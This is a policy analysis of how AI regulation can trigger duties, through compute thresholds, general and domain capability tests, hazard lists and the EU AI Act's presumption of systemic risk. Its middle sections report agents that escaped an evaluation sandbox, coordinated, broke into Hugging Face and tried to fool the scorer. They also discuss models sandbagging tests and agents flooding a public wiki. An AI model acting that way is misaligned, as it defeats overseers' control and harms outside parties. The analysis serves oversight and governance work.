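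Counting parameters would not solve the problem, because Ye and colleagues found that the diversity of the training data mattered more than size. A lightweight model they trained on more diverse data outperformed its much larger original by 67.5%. The usual domain tests don't fit these models either. A trial that measures how much a chatbot helps a novice makes little sense for a model that only completes genetic sequences. The sequence tests are also hard to interpret, since a model may rate a sequence as likely even if the sequence would not work in a living virus. The 66 models also did much worse on groups of viruses missing from their training data. A domain trigger for such models would need tests designed for them, and a good score on today's tests does not establish that a model is dangerous.

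Compute thresholds miss small distilled models, but a general score can often catch them. The 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 passed Burden and colleagues' test of generality, which the much larger Llama 3.1-405B failed. If a distilled model learns only one skill from its teacher, however, its average score stays low and only a domain test would catch it. Epoch AI reports a claim by the startup AISLE that even some small open models can recognise several of the software flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. This suggests that small models may hold part of a dangerous skill, but recognising a flaw is much easier than building a working attack, so it doesn't show that a small model has Mythos's cyber ability.

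A general-capability trigger should make the opposite error with a large model trained without hazardous data, catching it needlessly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developer excluded offensive cyber material from the training data. Beam was still competent at cyber tasks, within clear limits. Some hacking skill apparently comes with general programming skill, so excluding the data weakened the link between general and cyber ability but didn't eliminate it. Measuring how much the link weakened would require an otherwise identical model trained with the excluded data.

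Beam was also among the top models on virology tests, but its developer rated its biological risk as limited, arguing that it added almost nothing to what people could already do with open-weight models. If that is right, a trigger based on virology scores would also have caught Beam needlessly. A better test would not settle the disagreement, which is about what baseline to measure the added risk against.

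### Four ways of joining the triggers

A rule can combine a general and a domain-specific trigger in several ways:

- **Filter, then test.** Only models above a low general threshold take the domain test, and the duty applies to those that test positive.
- **Either one.** A high general score or a positive domain test is enough.
- **Both.** The duty applies only if a model has a high general score and also tests positive.
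- **Presumption with rebuttal.** A high general score brings a model under the rule unless its developer proves that it is harmless.

The table applies each rule to the same 1,000 models, 50 of them dangerous. The domain test misses 10% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 4% of harmless ones. The filter admits the top 30% on the general score, and the other rules use the top 10%. The figures for the presumption assume that half of the harmless models' developers can meet the standard of proof and that 2% of the dangerous models also escape the presumption. Each test costs $80,000, the middle of the earlier estimate for ten specialists for a week. Where a cell holds two numbers, the first is for a correlation of 0.9 and the second for 0.6.

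| Rule | Missed | Needless catches | Domain tests | Cost of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General trigger alone | 7 / 26 | 57 / 76 | 0 | $0 |
| Domain test alone | 5 | 38 | 1,000 | $80 million |
| Filter, then test | 5 / 14 | 10 | 300 | $24 million |
| Either one | 1 / 3 | 93 / 111 | 900 | $72 million |
| Both | 11 / 29 | 2 / 3 | 100 | $8 million |
| Presumption with rebuttal | 8 / 27 | 29 / 38 | up to 100 | up to $8 million |

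The filter and the "both" rule are logically the same because each requires a model to cross two thresholds. They perform differently because the filter's threshold can be set low when crossing it only leads to a test. At a correlation of 0.9, the filter misses no more models than testing every model would, with less than a third of the testing, but at 0.6 it misses nearly three times as many.

Accepting either trigger misses the fewest dangerous models, but it also catches more than twice as many harmless ones as the domain test alone. That makes the either-trigger rule suitable for a light duty, such as notifying a regulator. Requiring both triggers suits a duty as heavy as withdrawing a model, where a mistake would seriously harm an innocent developer, but at a correlation of 0.6 it misses more than half of the dangerous models.

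A rebuttable presumption makes the developer pay for testing and settles unclear cases in favour of caution. It does not apply to models below the general threshold. In the example, at a correlation of 0.6, it misses 27 dangerous models, 26 of which were below the threshold.

These figures assume that the two triggers err independently, which may not be true. If more capable models are better at recognising tests and hiding what they can do, the domain test is least reliable for the models that a filter sends to it. A developer that deliberately weakened a model's results on every test would defeat both triggers, and accepting either trigger as sufficient would then help much less than the table shows.

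*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes a "dual-trigger" framework for the AI Act that works mostly as a filter. Every general-purpose model would take inexpensive tests of general capability and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Those that scored high enough would go on to expensive tests of specific hazards, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Vanschoren acknowledges that a model well behind the frontier can still be dangerous, so models designed for or used in sensitive domains would go to the second stage whatever their general score.

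Vanschoren's second-stage tests are meant to reveal harmful tendencies as well as abilities, and a general filter is almost useless for predicting tendencies. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and how safely the models behaved when given the chance to misuse dangerous tools. A filter is still defensible here, because a model that is willing but unable to do harm poses little threat. However, the models exempted at the first stage will be about as badly behaved as those tested at the second.

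The exception for sensitive domains costs little compared with the harm it could prevent. Suppose 20 narrow biology models join the 1,000, five of them are dangerous, and all 20 have negligible general scores. The filter would miss all five. Testing all 20 at the same price per model would cost another $1.6 million and find four or five of the dangerous ones, if suitable tests existed. But Vanschoren's examples of sensitive domains are uses, such as medical diagnosis and critical infrastructure, and a developer can describe a model's intended use however it likes. An exception based on training data, like the American order's separate threshold for biological sequence models, would be harder to avoid.

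## Hazards nobody has listed

In the example of 1,000 models, a model counts as dangerous only if it has an ability that someone has thought to test for. A model that is dangerous in some other way would pass every domain test, however accurate. That possibility is the best reason for basing some duty on general capability alone.

One argument for general-capability triggers is that a list of dangerous abilities contains only the dangers its writers foresaw, and that more capable models can do more things nobody foresaw, some of which could cause severe harm. On this view, some duty should apply to any sufficiently capable model, whether or not anyone can name what is dangerous about it.

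*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* makes most of this argument in its case for a compute-triggered pause. OpenAI has accepted parts of it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called the company's own list of risks "almost certainly not exhaustive". In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, whether or not anyone has named a specific danger.

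### Additions and removals since 2023

OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, persuasion and "model autonomy", which covered a model's ability to copy itself, gather resources and do AI research. OpenAI chose them as the smallest set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. It also promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns". Its preparedness team had to look for new categories of risk and argue for adding them, and reported to the company's leaders every month.

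In April 2025 OpenAI started from a different belief, that only "a limited number of AI capabilities" could pose new risks of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A risk no longer made the main list just because there was a known path to such harm and a way to test for the capability. The harm also had to be one that people could not cause with the tools of 2021, and it had to be immediate or impossible to remedy.

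OpenAI dropped persuasion because it did not meet these criteria, and argued that many of the problems needed solutions at the level of society. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a new group of "research categories", which it would study without setting thresholds, because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It also split up autonomy, keeping self-improvement on the main list and moving self-replication and acting for long periods without direction to the research categories.

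A year later, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) addressed some of these risks again, covering harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI published it in May to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU.

| Hazard | December 2023 | April 2025 | May 2026, for legal compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tracked | Listed, with risk tiers |
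| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked | Listed, with risk tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research only | Listed, threat models unfinished |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Tracked | Dropped | Listed, approach "exploratory" |
| Self-improvement | Part of autonomy | Tracked | Part of loss of control |
| Self-replication | Part of autonomy | Research only | Part of loss of control |
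| Unknown hazards | Continual search | Periodic review of the list | Only "foreseeable and material" risks |

OpenAI still thought that monitoring a model for manipulation after release would usually work better than testing it beforehand. Google DeepMind reached a different view. Its first framework, in May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, DeepMind added harmful manipulation, drawing on its own research into how generative AI manipulates people.

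This history supports the premise that lists are incomplete, but it only partly supports the argument, because most of the known gaps concern dangers that people had thought of and left out. OpenAI's 2023 document already included manipulation and loss of control under other names. The companies later changed their minds about how severe the harm would be and whether anyone could measure it. Similarly, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos over cyber risk although its scaling policy had no cyber threshold.

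Such a gap still lets a dangerous model through, but adding the hazard to the list is a simpler remedy than a general trigger. OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable makes this harder, because even a well-understood danger stays off the main list until someone builds a test for it.

### Do more capable models bring more surprises?

The evidence on unlisted hazards is thinner. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2023 version, points to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its instructions. Olsson and colleagues found that this ability emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. The commentary infers that a model's risks could change over a threefold increase or less, so it prefers OpenAI's testing schedule to Anthropic's. OpenAI had promised to test again whenever effective compute more than doubled.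 A fivefold increase contains 2.3 doublings, so OpenAI would test at least twice while an ability emerged that quickly.

More recently, OpenAI was surprised by a model it had designed to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company as saying it saw "unwanted behavior that our existing deployment evaluations had not captured". OpenAI noticed the behavior because it was monitoring a limited group of internal users.

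Neither case shows how often surprises occur or whether they become more frequent as models become more capable. In-context learning is also mostly useful. It seems very plausible that more capable models will do more things nobody expected, but nobody appears to have counted how often this happens.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best test of the argument so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. It ran them as agents, copies of a model that carry out tasks by themselves, in computing environments it had meant to isolate. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to communicate, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release.

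OpenAI let a small outside team examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It seems they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer.

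OpenAI's lists covered a good deal of this. Hacking was a tracked capability, and OpenAI had given a "High" rating to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of comparable scale that played a smaller part in the attack. The 2025 framework warned that a model with both hacking skill and long-range autonomy might get past sandboxes and monitoring, which would leave OpenAI less able to track any other risk. A "High" rating therefore also called for safeguards against a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer did not intend) before large-scale use inside the company, though AI Lab Watch, reading the framework when it came out, was only fairly sure that the rating triggered this duty. The May 2026 framework also listed evading a developer's controls as a form of loss of control.

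The lists did not cover coordination among many agents. OpenAI's thresholds describe what one model can do or help a person do. METR found that the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone, partly because some ran experiments that endangered their own task to gather information for the rest. A test of single agents would have understated what the group could do. The closest entry was a research category that included "colluding with oversight models", but that concerns a model and its supervisors, whereas these agents colluded with their peers.

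The thresholds were also not built for this case, in which the test itself was the dangerous activity. Their safeguards mostly protect against models that have already tested as dangerous. OpenAI was monitoring its models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. It believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

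A LessWrong commenter wrote under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* that the behaviour was "already predicted long ago". The commenter meant this only in outline, and admitted to not having accurately predicted details such as agents recruiting others that had nearly used up their budgets. On that reading, coordination among agents was another danger that people had foreseen but developers had not listed. The case is good evidence against relying on a list, but weaker evidence that wholly unimagined dangers are common.

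A general trigger probably would have helped if it had required monitoring of everything the model did with tools, but a duty only to notify a regulator that the model existed would have changed nothing. OpenAI has since begun to require monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for every model "of Sol capability or higher". This is a general-capability trigger defined by comparison with a particular model. For Astra, whose cyber abilities might be "Critical", the company extended the monitoring to every use of the model with tools.

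General capability was far from the only cause, though. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among them. OpenAI also found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. The same model can therefore be much more or less dangerous depending on its task and surroundings. Measuring general capability can identify models worth watching, but it does little to predict when one of them will misbehave.

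### No line, no limit and nothing to test for

Even if both premises are true, a regulator cannot derive a threshold from them, because greater capability may bring more surprises at 10²⁴ operations just as at 10²⁶. One answer is to apply the duty to models clearly more capable than those already in wide use, on the theory that millions of users have had time to find the surprises in older ones. This is a sensible starting point, but harms can stay hidden through years of wide use, as regulators of chemicals have found. This approach also misses dangers that arise when someone gives an old model new tools or runs a thousand copies of it together.

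A more serious objection is that the argument could justify any burden. Suppose an unforeseen failure would cost $1 trillion. Preventing it is worth up to $100 million if a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing it, but only up to $1 million if the chance is 1 in a million. Nobody has evidence that would decide between these probabilities, because nobody has identified the danger. A regulator could use the same reasoning to demand a short report or to ban the model.

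The usual reply is to attach only duties that reveal hazards, such as open-ended testing, incident reports and access for outside researchers. These duties are less burdensome than a ban, and they produce the evidence missing from the calculation.

These duties can be expensive. METR's investigation took three people six days on OpenAI's premises and used roughly $400,000 of computing credits. Investigating twenty models a year on that scale would use about $8 million in credits, excluding staff pay. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Large developers can afford this, but if the threshold were low, the same duty would be a heavy burden on small companies.

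Critics also object that nobody can test for a danger without knowing what it is. OpenAI's 2023 framework, for example, included a sample scorecard with a row for "Unknown Unknowns", rated "Low" for illustration, but it defined the levels only for the four named risks. It is unclear what evidence could have justified that rating or raised it to "Medium". *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, argues that unknown unknowns can be a threat category without being identified first, because the point of the category is to cover threats nobody has identified.

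The defence works if the category creates a duty to search, but not if it requires a score. Developers can search for symptoms without knowing the cause. OpenAI, for example, has used AI models to search past ChatGPT conversations for points where the user's mood worsened and check whether the model's behaviour could explain it. Such a search can find problems nobody had listed. It will miss harms that leave the user content, so a developer needs several methods that look for different symptoms.

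A hazard found in the search can then become a domain-specific trigger. After the Hugging Face incident, for example, a developer could test whether agents told to work separately find ways to communicate, and how much more they achieve when they do. It could then set a threshold for that ability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August, but not whether coordination among agents will have its own threshold.

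A finding leads to a new threshold only if someone recognises its importance. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using a message board and forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp how significant the communication on the message board was, and the tests resumed. So a duty to search for hazards needs rules on who must be told the results and who can stop the work.

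Supporters of a pause also reply that a search helps only if the first serious surprise is survivable. OpenAI accurately calls the break-in a "warning shot", since the damage was limited and the company could change its practices afterwards. The next unlisted danger may not also appear first in a mild form. Someone who thinks it probably won't has a coherent case for stopping at a general threshold, but that case depends on an estimate of how AI development will go wrong, which doesn't follow from the lists being incomplete.

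OpenAI's proposal for safety documentation falls between searching and pausing. A developer would have to explain why a training run was safe before continuing it, so the absence of a known danger would no longer be enough. The burden would depend on the standard of proof. OpenAI doubts that the documents can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

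### Other ways to reach the unforeseen

A rule can also cover unlisted hazards through a catch-all clause, which extends its duties to any severe risk. The EU's code of practice, for instance, includes a procedure for identifying risks beyond those it lists. Such clauses work well for known dangers that the drafters left out, but less well for surprises, because someone has to recognise a risk before invoking the clause. The definition in OpenAI's governance framework covers "foreseeable and material" risks of severe harm, so a developer could comply in good faith and still do nothing about a danger that no one could have foreseen.

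The most common way to deal with unlisted hazards is to revise the list at intervals. METR notes that developers' safety policies allow for updates as understanding of the risks improves. But revision is slow. OpenAI's first framework lasted 16 months before the second replaced it, and another 16 months passed before the company announced a rewrite. The break-in at Hugging Face came only two months after an agent left the first message for others, on 12 May. A revision can also shorten the list, as OpenAI's second framework did by dropping persuasion.

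An incident-based trigger is faster because the duty begins when something happens, so nobody has to predict it. METR has proposed that AI companies log every case in which agents clearly violate their developers' or users' intentions, and investigate the most serious ones in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. In September 2026 OpenAI adopted a voluntary scheme for disclosing such behaviour, and *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports on cases from the previous six months.

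Incident triggers depend on someone noticing the incident and reporting it. OpenAI announced its disclosure scheme only after outsiders exposed a case it had kept to itself. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by the company's agents on a public German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Outsiders would have been much less likely to find the same behaviour on a company's own computers, so a voluntary scheme is weakest for models used only internally, such as the one behind the Hugging Face attack.

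The quality of the investigation matters too. OpenAI limited METR's work to seven questions and a period that ended on 13 July, before the agents gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, although METR says the company removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. METR admits that it knew while writing that the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. One LessWrong commenter therefore wants a law requiring companies to admit investigators once an incident passes a set level of severity, with the powers of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes.

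That level is itself a threshold, with the familiar trade-off. If only actual damage to outsiders counted, the trigger would have gone off in July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face. If any escape from a sandbox counted, it would have gone off about six weeks earlier, in late May, but it would also go off for many minor cases. METR's proposal handles this by requiring only a log entry for minor incidents and a full investigation for the worst ones.

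## The EU AI Act's presumption of systemic risk

The AI Act uses a general-capability trigger to decide which developers have extra duties, but many of those duties concern specific dangers. The European Commission, whose AI Office enforces this part of the law, publishes each provision on a separate page of its AI Act Service Desk. The pages for *Article 3*, *Article 51* and *Article 52* contain most of the classification rules. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left Articles 51 and 52 unchanged, according to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

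| Stage | Test | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | Broad ability. The Commission's guidelines look for more than 10²³ operations and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text | The developer checks its own model |
| High-impact capabilities | As capable as the most advanced models, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | The developer notifies the Commission |
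| Rebuttal | No systemic risk, because of the model's specific characteristics | The developer has to prove it |
| Designation | Capabilities or impact equivalent to high-impact capabilities | The Commission decides |
| Duties under the Code of Practice | Four named risks, plus any others the developer identifies | The developer assesses and reduces them |

### Which models are general-purpose

Under Article 3, a general-purpose AI model displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many other systems. A model that does not meet this definition cannot be classified as a model with systemic risk, however dangerous it is.

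The Act doesn't define significant generality. One of its recitals, which explain the law's purpose but aren't binding, suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should qualify. The Commission's 2025 guidelines instead use the compute and language test in the table. The guidelines, as quoted by Qureshi and colleagues, require language because it lets models communicate, store knowledge and reason, and because "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities".

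The recital's test and the guidelines' test can give different results. By the usual formula for training compute, a model with one billion parameters would need about 17 trillion training tokens to exceed 10²³ operations, more than Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B. Many models that satisfy the recital therefore fall below the guidelines' figure. The guidelines' test is also only indicative, so a model that generates speech in the form of song lyrics may pass it and still not count as general-purpose because it does too few things.

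Article 3 also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their developer places them on the market. OpenAI could therefore argue that the definition didn't cover the unreleased research model behind most of the break-in at Hugging Face. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) narrows this gap a little by treating a model with systemic risk as placed on the market if a company uses it in its own systems, even if the use is purely internal. But running a model in a hacking test probably still counts as research.

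### High-impact capabilities

Article 3 defines high-impact capabilities as those that at least match the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to those capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the model's reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through products that other companies build on the model.

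Article 51 provides two routes into the systemic-risk category. A general-purpose model enters by the first if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. By the second route, the Commission can designate a model that it decides has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

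Legally, compute is only evidence of capability. A developer whose model matches the best in the world with 9 × 10²⁴ operations has to notify the Commission, even though that is too little compute to trigger the presumption. But the developer has no official way to tell that its model qualifies. The scoring methods in the Joint Research Centre's collection could provide one. Article 51 lets the Commission add benchmarks to the rule but doesn't name any.

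The definition also seems to assume that models can be ranked on a single scale. If one model is best at programming and another at biology, a third could match the leaders on average, in every skill, or in only one, and the Act does not specify which counts. Suppose that Alder, the invented model that is strong in biology and weak elsewhere, matches the best general-purpose models in biology. Alder has high-impact capabilities if matching them in one skill is enough, but not if the comparison is overall. In the first case, the capability route works almost like a domain-specific trigger. Recital 111, which explains why the Act sets a compute threshold, says thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors of generality" as well as of capabilities and risk, so the overall comparison seems closer to what the drafters intended.

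The most advanced models have kept improving since the law's adoption, so the definition of high-impact capabilities has become harder to meet, while the threshold has stayed at 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A model just above the threshold today may be far behind the best. The Act still presumes that such a model has high-impact capabilities, although it would not meet a literal reading of the definition.

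### Notifying the Commission and arguing back

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability condition, or of learning that it will. If a company approves a 20-week training run at 10²⁴ operations a week, the total will pass 10²⁵ after ten weeks. The company knows this when it approves the plan, so the notice is due within two weeks of that decision. If the Commission discovers a model with systemic risk that nobody has reported, it can designate the model on its own initiative.

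Article 52 lets the developer submit arguments with its notice that the model, although it meets the condition, "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission must reject arguments that are not "sufficiently substantiated", and the model then remains in the category. The developer carries the burden of proof, so the Commission doesn't have to show that the model could hurt anyone.

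Technology's Legal Edge, a law-firm blog, summarises the Commission's guidelines as allowing a developer to contest the classification with evidence about the model's capabilities. Poor benchmark results would be one example. But if the notice is due before training starts, the developer can only send a forecast based on smaller models. A forecast of general ability may be good enough, but it is much harder to forecast that a model will be unable to help with a pathogen, because compute predicts skill in one domain less closely than it predicts average performance.

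Article 52 also doesn't expressly provide for a model that was at the frontier when its developer notified the Commission but has since fallen behind. Developers have a right to request reassessment only if the Commission designated their model individually. The Commission could presumably consider requests from other developers, but the article doesn't require it to. No attempted rebuttal appears to have become public.

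### Whether capability is enough

If a developer admits that its model is as capable as the most advanced models but can show that it is harmless, lawyers can find support in the Act both for applying the systemic-risk rules to the model and for exempting it.

Article 51 places any model with high-impact capabilities in the systemic-risk category, without a separate condition about danger. According to Recital 111, this is because "systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities". On this view, arguments about what the model can or cannot do in biology belong to a later stage, when the developer assesses its risks.

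The argument for releasing a model from the presumption starts from Article 52, which lets a developer argue that a model "meets that requirement" of high capability but poses no systemic risk. This provision would have no purpose if high capability were enough to establish systemic risk. The definition of systemic risk also supports the argument, since it requires a significant impact and the potential to spread, and a high score does not guarantee either.

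The provisions are best read as two successive presumptions. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and a model with high-impact capabilities is presumed to pose systemic risk. On this reading, the Commission never has to prove systemic risk under the capability route, but a developer may disprove it. The word "exceptionally" suggests that the drafters expected this to be rare.

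A developer could challenge either presumption, but each requires different evidence. The maker of an outdated model can challenge the presumption about capability by showing that the model lags behind the leaders. Strictly, this isn't the argument that Article 52 describes, because such a model doesn't meet the requirement. The maker of a model that matches the leaders but had no offensive cyber material in its training data would have to challenge the presumption about risk. Showing that the model is poor at hacking would not be enough, since the definition also covers biological weapons, manipulation and dangers that nobody has named. The developer cannot strictly prove that a model has no unnamed dangers, so the outcome depends almost entirely on how much evidence the Commission accepts as sufficient.

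The same uncertainty affects designation. If capability is enough, the Commission can designate an unusually efficient model based on its benchmark scores. If the Commission also has to show systemic risk, it needs evidence of how the model would cause harm, which is slower and more expensive to collect. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

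### Designation and the number of users

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel, a group of independent experts. It has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
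- training compute, or estimates of the cost, time or energy of training
- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as an example
- benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market
- the number of registered end-users

Most of these are again general measures. The annex mentions biological sequences but not weapons or cyberattacks, though the European Commission could consider a hacking test as an evaluation of capability. Some criteria depend on how people run the model. The Commission writes in its FAQ that autonomy or the use of tools "can be decisive" in a designation. These criteria are useful because the compute count doesn't change when a company gives an old model new tools or lets it work unsupervised for longer.

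The two criteria about users reflect how many people a model's faults could affect, not its general ability or a specific dangerous capability. A chatbot that gives slightly biased advice on job applications does little damage with a thousand users, but with a hundred million it could distort a labour market. The number of users is a poor guide to the danger of biological weapons, where one capable user may be enough to cause the harm.

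The annex presumes a high impact on the EU market once a developer has made a model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This presumption is much weaker than the one attached to 10²⁵ operations because it settles only one of the criteria the Commission has to weigh. Passing 10,000 users does not put a model in the systemic-risk category or oblige its developer to notify anyone.

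*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another external study for the Joint Research Centre, defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model. It treats some harms, such as bias, as systemic when a model is widely used, even if the model is much less capable than the most advanced ones. This is consistent with Recital 111, which offers reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, but less consistent with Article 3, where the definition ties every systemic risk to those capabilities. A company would therefore have a serious argument against a designation based only on user numbers.

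Counting registered users is also difficult for open-weight models. People who download a model and run it themselves don't have to register with the developer, so a very popular open model could have almost no registered users. The Commission can consider reach in other ways, but the annex's one numerical test works best for models that companies offer through accounts.

A developer can ask for reassessment no sooner than six months after a designation, and must give new, detailed and objective reasons. A large fall in the number of users might qualify. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, subject to protection for trade secrets. No such list appears to be public yet, so outsiders cannot check which models the Commission considers covered.

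### From a general threshold to four named risks

Once a model is in the category, its developer must assess and reduce the systemic risks it poses. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out procedures for doing this. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* records that most of the relevant developers have signed. Those that don't sign must comply in some other way. Signing doesn't give a developer a legal presumption of compliance with the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that only official EU standards can provide that presumption, and that the Commission has not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

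The Code's chapter on safety and security names four risks that every signatory must assess for every model in the category:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents**, including making it much easier for people to obtain or use such weapons.
- **Loss of control**, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence**, meaning help with large and sophisticated attacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
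- **Harmful manipulation**, meaning the deliberate distortion of what people believe or do, aimed at large populations or at people who make important decisions.

The law uses a general-capability trigger, the compute threshold, to determine which models need an assessment, but the assessment itself covers specific dangers. A developer must assess biological risk even if it built its model for programming. For each of the four risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. These tiers are domain-specific triggers that help determine which safeguards each model needs.

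The arrangement avoids some of the mistakes that would result if a general trigger set the safeguards directly. A developer whose model is very poor at biology must still assess it, but doesn't need the protections suitable for a model that can replace an expert. The arrangement does not address a dangerous model that never enters the category, because its developer has no duty to define tiers.

The Code also requires a search for other systemic risks, which proceeds in four steps:

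1. The developer lists risks that might come from the model, considering public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It has to use outside research, information about this and similar models, reports of incidents and near misses, and relevant information from the AI Office and the scientific panel.
2. It analyses each risk's nature, such as how fast the harm would spread and whether anyone could reverse it. It also looks for the source, which may be the model's abilities, its tendencies, or the tools and users it has.
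3. It decides which of the risks on the list are systemic.
4. It writes scenarios that describe how each of these risks could lead to harm, and then assesses them alongside the four named risks.

A chatbot might make some lonely users more isolated. Its developer might list this as a risk to public health after reading complaints or searching past conversations, and trace the harm to the model's tendency to flatter people and its large number of users. The developer would then have to decide whether the risk is systemic. Article 3 of the Act limits systemic risk to risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and the developer could argue that this one doesn't qualify because older and weaker chatbots flatter people too. It could drop the risk in good faith, although millions of people might be affected.

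The search for risks also starts largely from what people have already written down. The Code's rules on evaluation partly make up for this by calling for open-ended tests that look for unexpected behaviour. These tests are more likely than a review of past incidents to reveal a danger nobody has seen before.

### A protein model outside the definition

ESM3, a family of protein-design models from EvolutionaryScale, illustrates how these rules apply to a specialist model. A user gives the model part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and it fills in the rest. Anyone can download the version with 1.4 billion parameters, but the 7-billion and 98-billion versions are available only through an online service with safety filters.

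Qureshi and colleagues argue that the Commission should designate ESM3. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building the agent and turning it into a weapon. Modest help at several steps can compound. If the chance of success at each of four steps rises from 50% to 60%, the chance of completing all four roughly doubles, from about 6% to 13%.

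The evidence of danger is limited, however. Qureshi and colleagues based their judgements on ESM3's documentation and did not measure how much the model helps anyone. They also acknowledge that their seven steps simplify practical obstacles such as getting materials and laboratory access. Other researchers they cite think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real risk.

For the Act to apply to ESM3, the model must first count as general-purpose. It has more than a billion parameters, other software can easily build on it, and it can perform several protein tasks, such as generating sequences and predicting structures. Annex XIII also mentions biological sequences, which suggests that the drafters had such models in mind.

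The arguments that ESM3 is not a general-purpose model are stronger. The Commission's guidelines treat human language as the mark of generality, and ESM3 neither processes nor generates it. The guidelines also give a model trained specifically to represent physical systems as an example of one that isn't general-purpose. The annex's reference to biological sequences doesn't settle whether ESM3 qualifies, because it could also apply to a chatbot that can process DNA sequences. The Act's wording allows a broader reading, but Qureshi and colleagues accept that the law doesn't meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present.

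Their case is harder to make on compute than they suggest. They attribute 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations to the smallest version, about ten times the guidelines' figure for a general-purpose model. But training its 1.4 billion parameters once on the 771 billion tokens they report would take only about 6.5 × 10²¹ operations. The same calculation for the version with 98 billion parameters gives 4.5 × 10²³, so their figure is probably for that version, trained on more than two passes through the data. The smallest version, which worries them most because it can be downloaded and nobody can control its use, therefore seems to fail the guidelines' compute test as well as the language test.

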